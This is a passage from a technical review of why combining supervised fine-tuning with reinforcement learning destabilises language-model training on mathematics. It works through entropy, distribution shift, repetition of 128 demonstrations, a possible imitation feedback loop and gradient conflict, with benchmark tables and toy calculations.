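Combining the focal loss with RL on mathematics made training severely unstable. The combination scored 34.4 on AMC 2023, compared with 55.0 for RL alone, and 3.8 on AIME 2024, compared with 12.6. Both of its scores were well below those of the 7-billion-parameter model before any training. The paper also describes a collapse on tool use, but there the final score of 73.4 was only 3.7 points below RL alone and far above the untrained model's 46.2.

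This is the strongest evidence that training on improbable expert tokens can destroy a model's existing abilities, but the calculation above complicates the usual interpretation. The focal loss never pushes a token harder than plain SFT does. It removes most of the push on tokens to which the model already assigns high probability, so the improbable tokens dominate the direction of the update. The probable tokens may help keep plain SFT stable by reinforcing what the model and the expert have in common.

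When Zhang and colleagues mixed expert data into RL without importance weights, entropy rose sharply within the first 50 steps. With the weights, entropy fell sharply, to below its level under RL alone.

A two-token example shows the rise in entropy. A model that gives probability 0.99 to its own token and 0.01 to the expert's has an entropy of 0.06. If imitation makes the two tokens equally likely, entropy reaches 0.69. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) describes the general tendency. SFT minimises the forward KL divergence, which penalises a model for giving low probability to anything the expert writes. RL with a KL penalty minimises the reverse KL divergence, which lets the model settle on one good way of answering. Applying both can split probability between the expert's way of answering and the model's own.

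Importance weighting prevents this by nearly ignoring the improbable tokens, but it still reinforces the expert tokens to which the model already gives high probability, so the model becomes overconfident. *Learning to Reason under Off-Policy Guidance* describes the same problem. LUFFY therefore reshapes the weights to restore some influence to improbable tokens, which may bring back some of the instability. *RePO* (2026) reports erratic entropy, an exploding gradient and vanishing reward during LUFFY training on a hard subset of OpenR1-Math. But LUFFY's run on the 128 demonstrations was fairly steady, so reshaped weights don't always cause collapse.

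### A moving model and a fixed target

The mismatch between model and expert changes as training proceeds. Khan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *TMS*, call it supervision mismatch and measure it as

$$\text{PLD}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_x\big[D_{\text{KL}}\big(q(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\big)\big]$$

PLD stands for policy-label divergence, and $q$ is the distribution of the training solutions. The divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ is zero when $q$ and the policy agree, and grows as they differ more. With one reference solution per prompt, it reduces to $-\log\pi_\theta(y^*\mid x)$, the ordinary SFT loss. Khan and colleagues estimate it on held-out problems. They fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on MATH and also tracked its accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions not used in training.

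| Step | MATH accuracy | ARC-Challenge accuracy | Held-out loss | Training loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 48.1 | 66.9 | 1.88 | 1.85 |
| 500 | 52.5 | 59.1 | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| 1,000 | 56.5 | 52.3 | 0.44 | 0.42 |
| 2,000 | 61.2 | 49.5 | 0.67 | 0.15 |
| 5,000 | 62.4 | 45.2 | 0.98 | 0.04 |

After step 1,000, the model fits its training solutions more and more closely while its mismatch with unseen solutions grows. Khan and colleagues see this growing mismatch as a major cause of forgetting. The timing only partly supports them, because 14.6 points of the 21.7-point drop in ARC-Challenge accuracy came in the first 1,000 steps, when the mismatch with unseen solutions was still shrinking.

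A control experiment in the same paper tested how much of the forgetting came from foreign text and how much from imitation itself. Khan and colleagues trained some models on solutions from a stronger model, Llama-3.3-70B, and others on answers that the starting model had written. On ARC-Challenge, the 1.5-billion-parameter model lost 24.6 points with the stronger model's solutions and 15.5 with its own. The 3-billion-parameter model lost 37.8 and 28.7 points respectively, and the 8-billion-parameter model lost 30.9 and 19.9. Most of the forgetting therefore occurred even with the model's own text. With GRPO, no model lost more than 0.3 points.

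Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning*, tried to limit the shift directly by adding a clip to SFT like the one in GRPO. A token stops contributing once its probability has risen by 28% since the last reference copy of the model. Plain SFT on long mathematics solutions raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's average mathematics score from 38.0 to 48.0, but lowered its score on IFEval, a test of following instructions, from 73.9 to 54.4. With the clip, the IFEval score was 73.0. When they ran some plain SFT first and clipped only afterwards, it was 55.1, so the early, unrestricted imitation seems to have caused the drop.

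The total distance a model moves is a less reliable predictor of forgetting. Khan and colleagues find that models further from their starting point, measured by KL divergence, forget more, but *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) reports an RL model that retained more than an SFT model despite a larger KL divergence. Forgetting may depend more on which parts of the model change than on how far its outputs move.

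None of these runs reproduces the collapse. Their performance fell mostly on skills outside the training task, and their accuracy on the task itself rose, whereas HPT-G and ReLIFT-G lost accuracy on the problems they were training on.

### What a fall in mid-training would require

Distribution shift should cause a dip in performance when imitation begins. HPT-G and ReLIFT-G could imitate from early in training, but their performance fell midway through. Plain HPT also imitated R1's solutions to the same 128 problems, but without RL on those problems, and it finished 6.7 points higher than HPT-G. Imitating another model's text was therefore not enough to cause the collapse by itself, and something must have changed during training to make imitation more harmful.

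RL may have reopened the gap between the model and the demonstrations. *Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority* (2026) warns that standard SFT ignores a widening gap between the model and its data. If RL lowers the probability of an expert token from 0.9 to 0.1, the next imitation step pushes on it nine times as hard. But if the probability falls from 0.1 to 0.01, the push grows only from 0.90 to 0.99. A large increase therefore requires RL to lower the probability of expert tokens that the model had previously considered likely. If this happened, the SFT loss on the demonstrations should climb before accuracy drops.

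Alternatively, imitation may push the model equally hard throughout training but do more damage later. By the middle of training, the model has far more accuracy to lose, and RL may have made its policy as sharply peaked as that of an instruction-tuned model. Researchers could test this by saving copies of a model at several points in an RL run and giving each copy the same few imitation steps. If RL makes the model fragile, the later copies should lose more accuracy.

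A sudden fall also needs a threshold or feedback. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* describes a "breaking point" beyond which SFT begins to reorganise the model's internal circuits aggressively, although retention in its SFT run declined steadily from one pass to the next. A simpler candidate for the threshold is the limit on answer length. Yan and colleagues capped answers at 8,192 tokens, and a single pass of imitation raised the average answer length of Zhang and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model to 9,966. If imitation made HPT-G's answers similarly long, many would hit the cap before reaching a result and score zero on both $D_E$ and $D_I$. A moderate change in style could then look like a sudden loss of ability. This is only a conjecture, but the share of rollouts that reach the cap is easy to log.

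The clearest test would keep the HPT-G recipe and change only which model wrote the demonstrations. One run would use the starting model's own correct solutions to problems it can sometimes solve, and another would use R1's solutions to the same problems. If only the run with R1's solutions collapsed, the difference in style would be a necessary part of the cause. If both collapsed, something else would have to explain the collapses.

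## Overfitting when the same few examples are repeated

A model overfits when it learns details of its training examples that don't carry over to new problems. But HPT-G and ReLIFT-G lost accuracy on the demonstration problems themselves, so ordinary overfitting can't fully explain the drop. Yan and colleagues hypothesize that overfitting comes first and makes the policy easy for later imitation steps to break.

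### Counting the passes

A 600-step run passes through the 128 demonstrations in $D_E$ 600 times. Other studies that mix imitation and reinforcement learning also call their expert data limited, but their sets are much larger. CHORD is Zhang and colleagues' mixed method, and DataMind is the training recipe in *Scaling Generalist Data-Analytic Agents*.

| Method | Task | Demonstrations | Model parameters |
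|---|---|---|---|
| FEST and its baselines | Mathematics | 128 | 1.5 billion |
| CHORD | Tool use | 500 | 3 billion |
| CHORD | Mathematics | 5,000 | 7 billion |
| DataMind | Data analysis | 11,707 | 7 and 14 billion |

Repetition differs even more than set size. CHORD's mathematics runs use 64 demonstrations per step for at most 1,500 steps, so they make at most 96,000 draws from 5,000 demonstrations, or about 19 passes. Its tool-use runs use 96 per step for 100 steps, which is also about 19 passes through its 500 demonstrations. A demonstration in $D_E$ therefore comes up about thirty times as often as one in CHORD. A larger set does not guarantee stability, since DataMind's runs lost entropy when the supervised weight stayed high.

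The figure of 600 is the number of passes the model makes over each prompt, and only some of those passes involve imitation. In RL-G, all 600 are reinforcement learning. Plain ReLIFT took about one SFT step for every 20 RL steps, or about 30 SFT steps in a full run. If each step used 64 demonstrations, the buffer size that Ma and colleagues recommend, the model imitated the whole set only about 15 times. HPT imitates a demonstration only when all eight attempts at its prompt fail, so it may imitate a hard one hundreds of times and an easy one hardly at all.

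A pass through a tiny set also involves little training. FEST makes four parameter updates per step, or 2,400 in a run. Training on one demonstration at a time would reach the same number of updates after six passes through 400 demonstrations.

### Repeated imitation

Yan and colleagues also trained on the 128 demonstrations without any RL on $D_I$, using either SFT alone or SPIN (self-play fine-tuning), which trains the model to prefer each demonstration to its own answer. They report that both methods overfitted severely from the earliest stages. SPIN's test accuracy peaked early and then fell quickly, and they stopped both runs before step 600.

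SPIN may have declined partly because it treats the model's own answer as the worse one even when it is correct. Once the model can solve a problem, SPIN keeps pushing it away from working solutions. SFT alone is a cleaner test of imitation, and its results suggest that 128 long solutions aren't enough to sustain training. However, HPT-G and ReLIFT-G ran RL on tens of thousands of other problems at the same time, which should have limited the damage.

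Zhang and colleagues made a 3-billion-parameter model worse with SFT on 5,000 demonstrations, which looks like another case of overfitting to a small set. Adding RL after the SFT raised the model's AMC score from 22.5 to 36.2, but it reached 39.1 with RL alone. A small mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token, fell from 49.5 to 29.6 on tool use after SFT.

Repetition is an unlikely cause of these falls, because SFT ran for at most three passes. The models may have been too weak to absorb the expert data, or may still have been in the early dip that the 7-billion-parameter model recovered from.

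Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence in *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, because they varied repetition deliberately. They fine-tuned base models on long reasoning solutions for a fixed 51,200 updates, so doubling the number of passes over the data halved the number of different demonstrations. The scores below are average accuracies on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

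| Passes | Different demonstrations | Olmo3-7B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51,200 | 17.2 | 15.0 | 8.4 |
| 8 | 6,400 | 36.5 | 33.4 | 29.1 |
| 32 | 1,600 | 38.8 | 36.2 | 22.9 |
| 128 | 400 | 38.4 | 30.4 | 12.4 |

Olmo3-7B did far better with 128 passes through 400 demonstrations than with one pass through 51,200. By 32 passes, all three models had memorised their training solutions, meaning that their top prediction for the next token was always correct. The loss on unseen solutions kept rising with repetition, a standard sign of overfitting, yet Olmo3-7B's accuracy on the benchmarks did not fall. Part of the gain came from learning to finish its answers, which Olmo3-7B did in only 24% of attempts after a single pass but 89% after 32 passes.

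Repetition therefore isn't always harmful, even when a model has memorised every demonstration. But the smallest of the three models peaked at eight passes and then lost more than half its accuracy. Repetition alone can't explain that decline, because the 128-pass run also had the fewest different demonstrations. If the pattern extends to smaller models, a 1.5-billion-parameter model with 128 demonstrations would be at even greater risk. None of these runs included RL, so they can't show what happens to memorised solutions once reward begins to change the policy.

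### Repeated reward

Reinforcement learning can also overfit a model to a small set of prompts. It raises the probability of whichever of the model's own answers happen to succeed, instead of training the model to copy a fixed text. On 128 prompts, the model can learn the answers themselves or a narrow set of methods that suits those problems.

Once training accuracy on $D_E$ is close to 100%, as it was in RL-G, further repetition has less and less effect. If the model solves every prompt 99% of the time, all eight attempts succeed for about 118 of the 128 prompts, and those prompts produce no gradient. In most of the remaining ten, seven attempts are right and one is wrong, which gives the wrong answer an advantage of −0.875 and each correct one +0.125. Late in training, reward training therefore mainly suppresses rare mistakes on a few prompts, which may be why RL-G stayed fairly steady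 through 600 passes.

The evidence that RL-G overfitted is its Pass@8 on the test questions, which was almost five points below plain RL's, although its Avg@8 was slightly higher. Average accuracy can hold steady while Pass@8 falls if the model solves some questions more reliably and stops solving others. Suppose it solves each of two questions a quarter of the time, which gives each a 90% chance of at least one success in eight attempts. If it then solves one of them half the time and the other never, its average accuracy is still a quarter, but its mean Pass@8 drops to about 50%. Yan and colleagues interpret RL-G's lower Pass@8 in this way, as a loss of diversity in its reasoning.

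The gap rests on few questions, however. Converted from percentages to counts, the results are:

| Test set | Questions | Solved at least once, RL | Solved at least once, RL-G |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 11 | 10 |
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 10 | 7 |
| AMC 2023 | 40 | 34 | 29 |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 457 | 453 |
| OlympiadBench | 674 | 425 | 429 |
| Minerva | 272 | 132 | 124 |

RL-G solved 17 fewer questions out of 1,546. Nine of these are from the three smallest sets, and they account for 4.3 points of the 4.8-point drop in the average because every set has equal weight. On the two largest sets, the changes cancel out. The drop is consistent with overfitting, but it is small and comes from one training run of each kind.

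RL-G also did more RL than the plain run, because it drew another 128 prompts from $D_E$ at every step. Extra RL could narrow a model's answers whether or not the prompts repeat. A run with 256 prompts per step from $D_I$ would separate the effect of extra RL from the effect of repetition.

### RL after too much imitation

Several studies have examined how the length of SFT affects a later RL stage. They test whether repeated imitation leaves a model in a state that makes RL go wrong, but they don't reproduce the conditions of HPT-G because they use the two-stage recipe, in which imitation stops before RL begins.

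In *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of models of up to 12 billion parameters and found that the best model after SFT was often not the best after RL. Models trained on the same data for eight passes scored higher after SFT than those trained for two, but visibly worse after RL. For a 12-billion-parameter Mistral model, SFT scores kept improving up to four passes, but the final result stopped improving after two.

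Overfitting began before RL started. With more passes through the data, the loss on held-out solutions eventually rose steeply, even as benchmark scores improved. For Llama3-8B-Instruct, this held-out loss explained 88% of the variation in final results across training recipes, while accuracy after SFT explained 57%. A little repetition still helped, since two passes through half the data usually gave better results than one pass through all of it.

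Aphale and Liu (2026) propose a mechanism in *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*. They fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-Coder-3B on 5,000 programming problems with worked solutions, making between 1.0 and 5.8 passes over the data. They then trained each version with GRPO for the same 400 steps on about 1,100 other problems. Pass@1 is the chance that a single answer is correct, and pass@10 is the chance that at least one of ten answers is correct. The figures are averages over three random seeds.

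| Passes of SFT | Entropy before RL | Pass@1 before RL | Highest pass@10 during RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.227 | 0.151 | 0.806 |
| 1.9 | 0.163 | 0.163 | 0.750 |
| 2.9 | 0.156 | 0.159 | 0.671 |
| 3.8 | 0.171 | 0.173 | 0.608 |
| 5.8 | 0.120 | 0.187 | 0.481 |

With longer SFT, the model looked better before RL but did worse during it. In one seed, pass@10 for the model given 5.8 passes of SFT fell abruptly from 0.527 at step 50 to 0.176 at step 200, then recovered to 0.331 by the end. This resembles the mid-training drops in HPT-G and ReLIFT-G, but this RL run included no imitation.

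Their explanation starts from the groups that give no gradient. For a prompt that the model solves with probability $p$, the expected variance of the advantages in a group of $g$ answers is

$$\mathbb{E}[\sigma^2] = p(1-p)\,\frac{g-1}{g}$$

This shrinks to zero as $p$ approaches 0 or 1. Aphale and Liu define a threshold $p^*$ as the success rate below which more than half of all groups have equal rewards:

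$$(1-p^*)^g + (p^*)^g = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

With eight answers per group, half the groups carry no signal at a pass rate of $p^* = 0.083$. Doubling the group to 16 answers only halves $p^*$, to 0.042. At step 200 the failing run had a pass@1 of 0.020, at which 85% of groups of eight carry no signal. Aphale and Liu describe a self-reinforcing cycle in which low entropy makes the answers alike, the answers then earn equal rewards and produce no gradient, and the policy stagnates and degrades further.

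The threshold explains why a model's pass@1 might stay low after it drops, but it explains the drop itself less well. The model began RL with a pass@1 of 0.187, well above the threshold, when only about 19% of groups should have lacked a gradient. By step 50, its pass@1 had already fallen to 0.085. A missing gradient would leave the policy roughly unchanged, so something else must have lowered pass@1 to the threshold.

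Another of their own experiments is hard to reconcile with the theory. They repeated the longest SFT run with label smoothing, which trains the model to spread a little probability over every token. Pass@1 before RL rose to 0.600, far above the threshold, but pass@10 during RL peaked at 0.214, the lowest peak in the study. They conclude that high entropy isn't enough if the extra probability goes to useless tokens.

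The size of the effect is also uncertain. The scores of 0.806 and 0.481 come from 20 answers to each of 40 problems during training. When Aphale and Liu tested the finished models with 128 answers per problem, pass@10 was 0.597 after one pass of SFT and 0.553 after 5.8 passes, a much smaller gap. DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, which began RL with a pass@1 of at least 0.351, showed no such reversal and improved slightly at every length of SFT.

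A model can score well after SFT and then respond badly to RL for reasons other than repetition. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning*, trained models on the same demonstrations with different SFT losses and found that the models' ranking changed after identical RL. They attribute this to distribution shift, the mismatch between the text in the demonstrations and the text the model writes during RL. When they gave less weight to tokens whose continuation in the demonstration was improbable for the model, one 1.7-billion-parameter model reached 38.3% on logic puzzles after RL, compared with 13.1% when RL followed ordinary SFT. Distribution shift could therefore account for some of what looks like overtraining.

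### A possible feedback loop

Overfitting usually develops gradually, so a sudden drop needs something that amplifies a small disturbance. HPT's switching rule could do this when the model is trained on $D_E$ with both signals. The loop below is an inference from that rule, and none of the studies cited here tests it:

1. The model solves nearly all of the 128 prompts. Groups with eight correct answers give no RL gradient, so nothing actively maintains the policy on those prompts.
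2. The model fails all eight attempts at some prompt, which switches imitation on for that prompt.
3. The imitation step pulls the shared parameters towards R1's style and makes the model less reliable on other prompts.
4. More prompts fail all eight attempts, more imitation follows, and accuracy falls faster.

Some arithmetic shows where such a loop could run. Suppose that the model solves every prompt in $D_E$ with the same probability. The 128 prompts then divide on average as follows:

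| Success rate | No update (all eight correct) | RL (mixed results) | Imitation (all eight wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 118 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 55 | 73 | 0 |
| 0.5 | under 1 | 127 | under 1 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 121 | 7 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 73 | 55 |
| 0.02 | 0 | 19 | 109 |

RL strongly counteracts the loop at first. If accuracy slips from 99% to 50%, the number of prompts with an RL gradient rises from 10 to 127, while imitation hardly increases. Below a success rate of about 0.3, the balance shifts quickly toward imitation, which overtakes RL at 0.083. Aphale and Liu calculate the same threshold, because HPT uses imitation on prompts whose eight attempts all fail. On $D_I$, failed groups give no gradient, so the reward signal that could repair the policy weakens there as accuracy falls.

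Chance failures on a well-solved prompt can't start the process, because at a success rate of 0.9, the probability of eight failures in a row is one in 100 million. The trigger would have to be either a fault that affects many prompts at once, such as answers that exceed the length limit, or a few prompts that the model still usually fails. If a prompt had a success rate of 0.1, the model would imitate that prompt's solution about 43 times in 100 steps. Average accuracy on $D_E$ could stay near 100% while the model imitated one or two R1 solutions this often. The repetition would be severe and concentrated on the texts that the model is least likely to write.

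In ReLIFT-G, the buffer would slow the loop down, but less so when failures are frequent. With a buffer of 64, three failures per step would lead to one SFT step about every 21 steps, while 55 failures per step would lead to one almost every step. With 55 failures per step, training would come close to the variant that Ma and colleagues saw collapse, which took an SFT step after every RL step.

HPT trained steadily on the full data set despite being exposed to the same loop, which is a serious objection to this account. The rule alone is evidently not enough to cause collapse. If the loop did operate in HPT-G, repetition must have made the policy easier to damage or each imitation step more damaging.

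Logging a few quantities would settle much of this. If the loop is real, the number of prompts in $D_E$ that receive the SFT loss should start rising before accuracy on $D_I$ falls. Accuracy on a fixed sample of $D_I$ should also be lower just after steps with heavy imitation than just before them. If accuracy falls first, the extra imitation is a result of the collapse and can't have started it. Logging the success rate of each prompt in $D_E$ would also help, since the average could be 98% even if the model never solves two of the prompts.

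A stronger test would restart the run from a copy of HPT-G saved shortly before the drop, once with the rule kept and once with imitation switched off. If both runs collapsed, the loop would not be the cause. To test repetition itself, researchers could train HPT-G with 128, 512 and 2,048 demonstrations while still drawing 128 per step, which would cut the number of passes from 600 to 150 and then to about 38. Yan and colleagues varied the size of $D_E$ between 64 and 512 only for FEST, so the size at which HPT-G would stop collapsing, if there is one, is unknown.

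## Conflict between the two gradients in direction and size

One version of Yan and colleagues' hypothesis is that the collapse comes from SFT gradients that conflict with a policy RL has already optimised. Two gradients conflict when they point more than 90 degrees apart, so that a small step along one worsens the other's objective. Whether a mixed step then lowers reward also depends on the length of each gradient and on the supervised weight $\mu$.

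### When a mixed step lowers reward

Let $g_{\text{RL}}$ be the direction in parameter space that raises expected reward fastest, and $g_{\text{SFT}}$ the direction that raises the log-probability of the demonstrations fastest. A mixed step of size $\eta$ changes the parameters by

$$\Delta\theta = \eta\,\big[(1-\mu)\,g_{\text{RL}} + \mu\,g_{\text{SFT}}\big]$$

If the step is small, reward changes by approximately the dot product of $g_{\text{RL}}$ with this step:

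$$\Delta J_{\text{RL}} \approx \eta\,\big[(1-\mu)\,|g_{\text{RL}}|^2 + \mu\, g_{\text{RL}}\cdot g_{\text{SFT}}\big]$$

Reward rises only if the bracket is positive. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CORD*, state an equivalent condition for the sum of any two losses. When the gradients conflict, the cosine $c$ of the angle between them is negative, and the condition becomes a limit on the supervised weight:

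$$\mu < \frac{|g_{\text{RL}}|}{|g_{\text{RL}}| + |c|\,|g_{\text{SFT}}|}$$

For example, suppose a model has two parameters and $g_{\text{SFT}} = (-3, 4)$. If $g_{\text{RL}} = (1, 0)$, the bracket is $1 - 4\mu$, so reward rises only if $\mu$ is below 0.25. If the RL gradient later shrinks to $(0.1, 0)$, the bracket becomes $0.01(1-\mu) - 0.3\mu$, and the limit on $\mu$ falls to about 0.032. A constant weight of 0.2 would therefore raise reward early in training and lower it later, even though neither gradient has changed direction.

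Both objectives can improve even when the gradients conflict. In the first case, any weight between 0.107 and 0.25 improves both reward and imitation. In the second, the range is 0.012 to 0.032.

RL gradients shrink as a model masters its training problems, roughly in proportion to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the success rate. In the table, the RL gradient has length 1 at $p = 0.5$, and $g_{\text{SFT}}$ stays fixed at $(-3, 4)$.

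| Success rate | Length of RL gradient | Limit on $\mu$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.04 | 0.013 |
| 0.9 | 0.36 | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 0.36 | 0.11 |
| 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.013 |

With a constant weight of 0.1, reward in this toy model rises until the success rate reaches about 0.91. Above that point imitation pulls the success rate down, and just below it the RL gradient is strong enough to push it back up. So conflict alone should make a run stall below its best rather than collapse suddenly. For the success rate to keep falling, something would first have to push it below about 0.09, where the RL gradient is weak again. Even then it may not keep falling, because imitation is supposed to help on prompts the model fails, and the two gradients could well agree there.

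In HPT-G and ReLIFT-G, the model had nearly mastered $D_E$, so the RL gradient from $D_E$ must have been small. But the model still failed many problems in $D_I$, so the total RL gradient was probably well above zero.

The calculation also assumes that the model moves exactly along the weighted sum. Yan and colleagues used AdamW, an optimiser that carries over part of its earlier updates and rescales each parameter's update by the recent size of its gradients. Yu and colleagues point out that this can change the direction of the step.

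### Gradient size

GRPO's clip does not restrain imitation, so the relative size of the two gradients matters. Yan and colleagues measured the gradient norms of two losses, each used alone. The GRPO gradient had a norm below 0.1. One version of FEST applies a preference loss to the demonstrations, which makes the expert's whole solution more probable relative to the model's own answer. The gradient of this loss had a norm of 10 to 100, at least a hundred times as large. The preference loss sums log-probabilities over thousands of tokens, while the GRPO loss divides by the maximum answer length of 8,192. Yan and colleagues multiply the preference loss by 0.01 to compensate. A second version of FEST replaces it with token-level losses that don't need this correction.

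The hundredfold gap doesn't apply to the runs that collapsed, HPT-G and ReLIFT-G, because they used plain SFT. An SFT loss averaged over tokens should have a far smaller gradient than one summed over a whole solution. Yan and colleagues don't report the gradient norm for the averaged loss.

Their settings also shrink any total gradient longer than 1 to a length of 1, and discard any step whose gradient is longer than 80. This limits the damage from a single step but doesn't correct an imbalance between the two gradients. If imitation contributes a gradient of length 5 and RL one of length 0.1, shrinking the total about fivefold reduces the RL gradient to 0.02.

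Separate SFT steps, as in ReLIFT-G, could have a disproportionate effect for another reason. At its usual settings, AdamW scales updates by an average over roughly the last 1,000 gradients. An occasional SFT gradient ten times as large as the surrounding RL gradients would barely change that average, so it would move the model almost ten times as far as one of them. This is an inference from how the optimiser works, and it applies only if both kinds of step share one optimiser.

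Comparisons of finished models also show that SFT moves parameters further than RL. For mathematics, *Enough is as good as a feast* (2026) reports a total change of 6.5 after SFT, 2.36 after SFT on the model's own correct answers, and 0.78 after RL. Much of the gap therefore seems to come from imitating text from another source. In *Decouple before Integration*, Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2026) found that SFT changed a 7-billion-parameter model about 30 times as much as RL did. However, total movement also depends on the learning rate, and for the models they trained themselves, they used a learning rate 50 times as high for SFT as for RL.

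Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists*, studied how training on one task damages another by training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics, science, logic and code in sequence. With SFT, accuracy on logic puzzles fell from 31% to 9%, while with RL it rose to 43%. The parameter changes had an average length of 7.4 under SFT and 0.03 under RL. The cosine similarities between changes for different tasks had magnitudes of around 0.1 under SFT, with some negative, and around 0.00001 under RL.

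Their explanation is that the advantages in a GRPO group sum to zero, so any gradient direction that all the rollouts share cancels out. Only the differences between rollouts remain, and these are small because the same model wrote them all. They prove that the overlap between two tasks' RL gradients is at most $V_iV_j$, where $V$ measures the size of these differences within groups. For SFT the limit is $M_iM_j$, where $M$ is the full size of the gradient on the expert's text.

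This is only indirect evidence about mixed training, because the study never compares an SFT gradient with an RL gradient. The same reasoning would limit the overlap between the two to $MV$, while RL's progress is at most $V^2$. If $M$ is much larger than $V$, an SFT gradient that points even slightly against the RL gradient could outweigh that progress.

### Equal weights and BRIDGE

Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) tested a constant mixture in *Beyond Two-Stage Training*. They trained three models for two passes over 8,500 mathematics problems with solutions from DeepSeek-R1, applying both losses to the same problems with equal weight ($\mu = 0.5$). The scores are average accuracies on five mathematics tests.

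| Model | SFT | RL | Equal mixture | SFT, then RL | BRIDGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 27.9 | 32.2 | 29.4 | 32.2 | 36.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 18.3 | 21.8 | 20.0 | 18.9 | 24.7 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 37.6 | 42.9 | 40.1 | 45.5 | 49.9 |

The equal mixture did worse than RL alone on every model. It lost 2.8 to 8.8 points even on MATH-500, so the small test sets don't fully explain the gap. When Yan and colleagues used a fixed weight on their full data set, the mixture also scored below RL alone, by 2.5 points.

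Under the equal mixture, reward on Qwen2.5-3B rose slowly and didn't fall suddenly. That looks like the stall in the toy model, but it doesn't prove that the gradients conflicted. Because the optimiser rescales the combined update, a large SFT gradient can leave less of each step for RL even when the two gradients are perpendicular. Chen and colleagues conclude that some supervised updates don't help reward, but they don't report the angle between the gradients.

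Their method, BRIDGE, tries to learn which supervision is useful. It adds a small adapter $w$, a set of low-rank matrices, to the model's main parameters $\theta$. In its ideal form it solves a bilevel problem, in which one optimisation contains another:

$$\max_w J_{\text{SFT}}(w,\theta^*(w)) \quad\text{where}\quad \theta^*(w) = \arg\max_\theta J_{\text{RL}}(\theta,w)$$

Here $J_{\text{SFT}}$ is the log-probability of the demonstrations and $J_{\text{RL}}$ is the RL objective. The adapter should make the demonstrations as probable as possible, on condition that the main parameters are the best ones for reward. Solving this exactly would mean finishing an RL run for every change to the adapter, so BRIDGE approximates it with three updates per step:

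1. The main parameters $\theta$ take an ordinary mixed step.
2. An auxiliary copy, $\hat\theta$, takes a step with RL alone.
3. The adapter moves to increase $\mu J_{\text{SFT}}(\theta,w) + (1-\mu)\,[J_{\text{RL}}(\theta,w) - J_{\text{RL}}(\hat\theta,w)]$.

The bracketed term in the third update compares the mixed parameters with the RL-only copy on the same rollouts. If imitation has reduced reward, this term is negative, and the update changes the adapter to make up the difference.

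Removing the third update lowered the Qwen3-8B-Base score from 49.9 to 40.3, about the same as the equal mixture. With the update, constant supervised weights of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 gave 49.0, 49.9 and 47.2, all above RL alone, so a high constant weight is not always harmful. The size of the benefit is less certain, because about half of BRIDGE's lead over the equal mixture comes from AMC 2023, which has 40 questions, each answered once. On MATH-500, BRIDGE scored 79.0 and the equal mixture 72.2.

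Chen and colleagues also inserted SFT updates into the RL stage of the two-stage recipe. The average on Qwen2.5-3B fell from 32.2 to 31.4 with an update every ten steps and to 31.5 with one every five. These updates were more frequent than plain ReLIFT's but lowered the average by less than a point, so alternating the two losses did little harm with thousands of demonstrations.

### Two theorems on training in stages

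*On the Non-decoupling of Supervised Fine-tuning and Reinforcement Learning in Post-training* (Niu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) argues that whichever method comes second damages the result of the first, and proves one theorem for each order.

The first theorem starts with a model that matches the distribution of the demonstrations exactly. RL then reaches the best possible balance between reward $r$ and a KL penalty of strength $\beta$ for moving away from that model. The resulting policy is

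$$\pi_{\text{RL}}(y\mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. The SFT loss changes by the average of $\log Z(x) - \mathbb{E}_y[r(x,y)]/\beta$, with $y$ drawn from the demonstrations, and Jensen's inequality shows that this is never negative. The result is intuitive, because a model that already has the lowest possible SFT loss can't improve on it.

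However, the change is zero if every demonstration is correct, because all of the model's answers then earn the same reward. RL multiplies their probabilities by the same factor, $Z(x)$ cancels that factor, and the policy doesn't change. So the theorem doesn't establish a conflict when a checker has verified all the demonstrations.

The second theorem covers SFT after RL. It assumes that SFT moves the policy by a KL divergence of at least $a$, and that reward falls by at least $\lambda$ times the divergence. Reward must then fall by at least $a\lambda$. This result depends mainly on the second assumption, which can fail when a correctness checker assigns the reward. Two correct solutions in different styles earn the same reward, so a policy could move from one style to the other without losing reward. The question in HPT-G is whether imitation makes that move safely.

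Niu and colleagues tested both orders on Qwen3-0.6B, which they trained to judge whether English sentences are grammatical. When RL followed SFT, the SFT loss rose abruptly and eventually exceeded that of the untrained model. When SFT followed RL, reward fell sharply as soon as SFT began. It ended at 0.343 on a scale from −1 to 1, compared with 0.385 for the untrained model.

That sharp fall resembles the collapse more closely than the slow learning Chen and colleagues saw. But the demonstrations here were the correct labels, so imitation and reward favoured the same answers. A successful SFT stage should have raised accuracy above the untrained model's, so the fall may be due more to how that stage was set up than to a basic conflict between the objectives. The experiment also ran each method as a complete stage, so it doesn't test mixed updates.

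### Measurements of the angle

Lv and colleagues reach the opposite theoretical conclusion, that joint training has no "intrinsic conflict". They derive SFT and RL from one objective, which rewards correct answers and closeness to the demonstrations. But this doesn't rule out conflict, because any two objectives can be added into one even when their gradients point in different directions.

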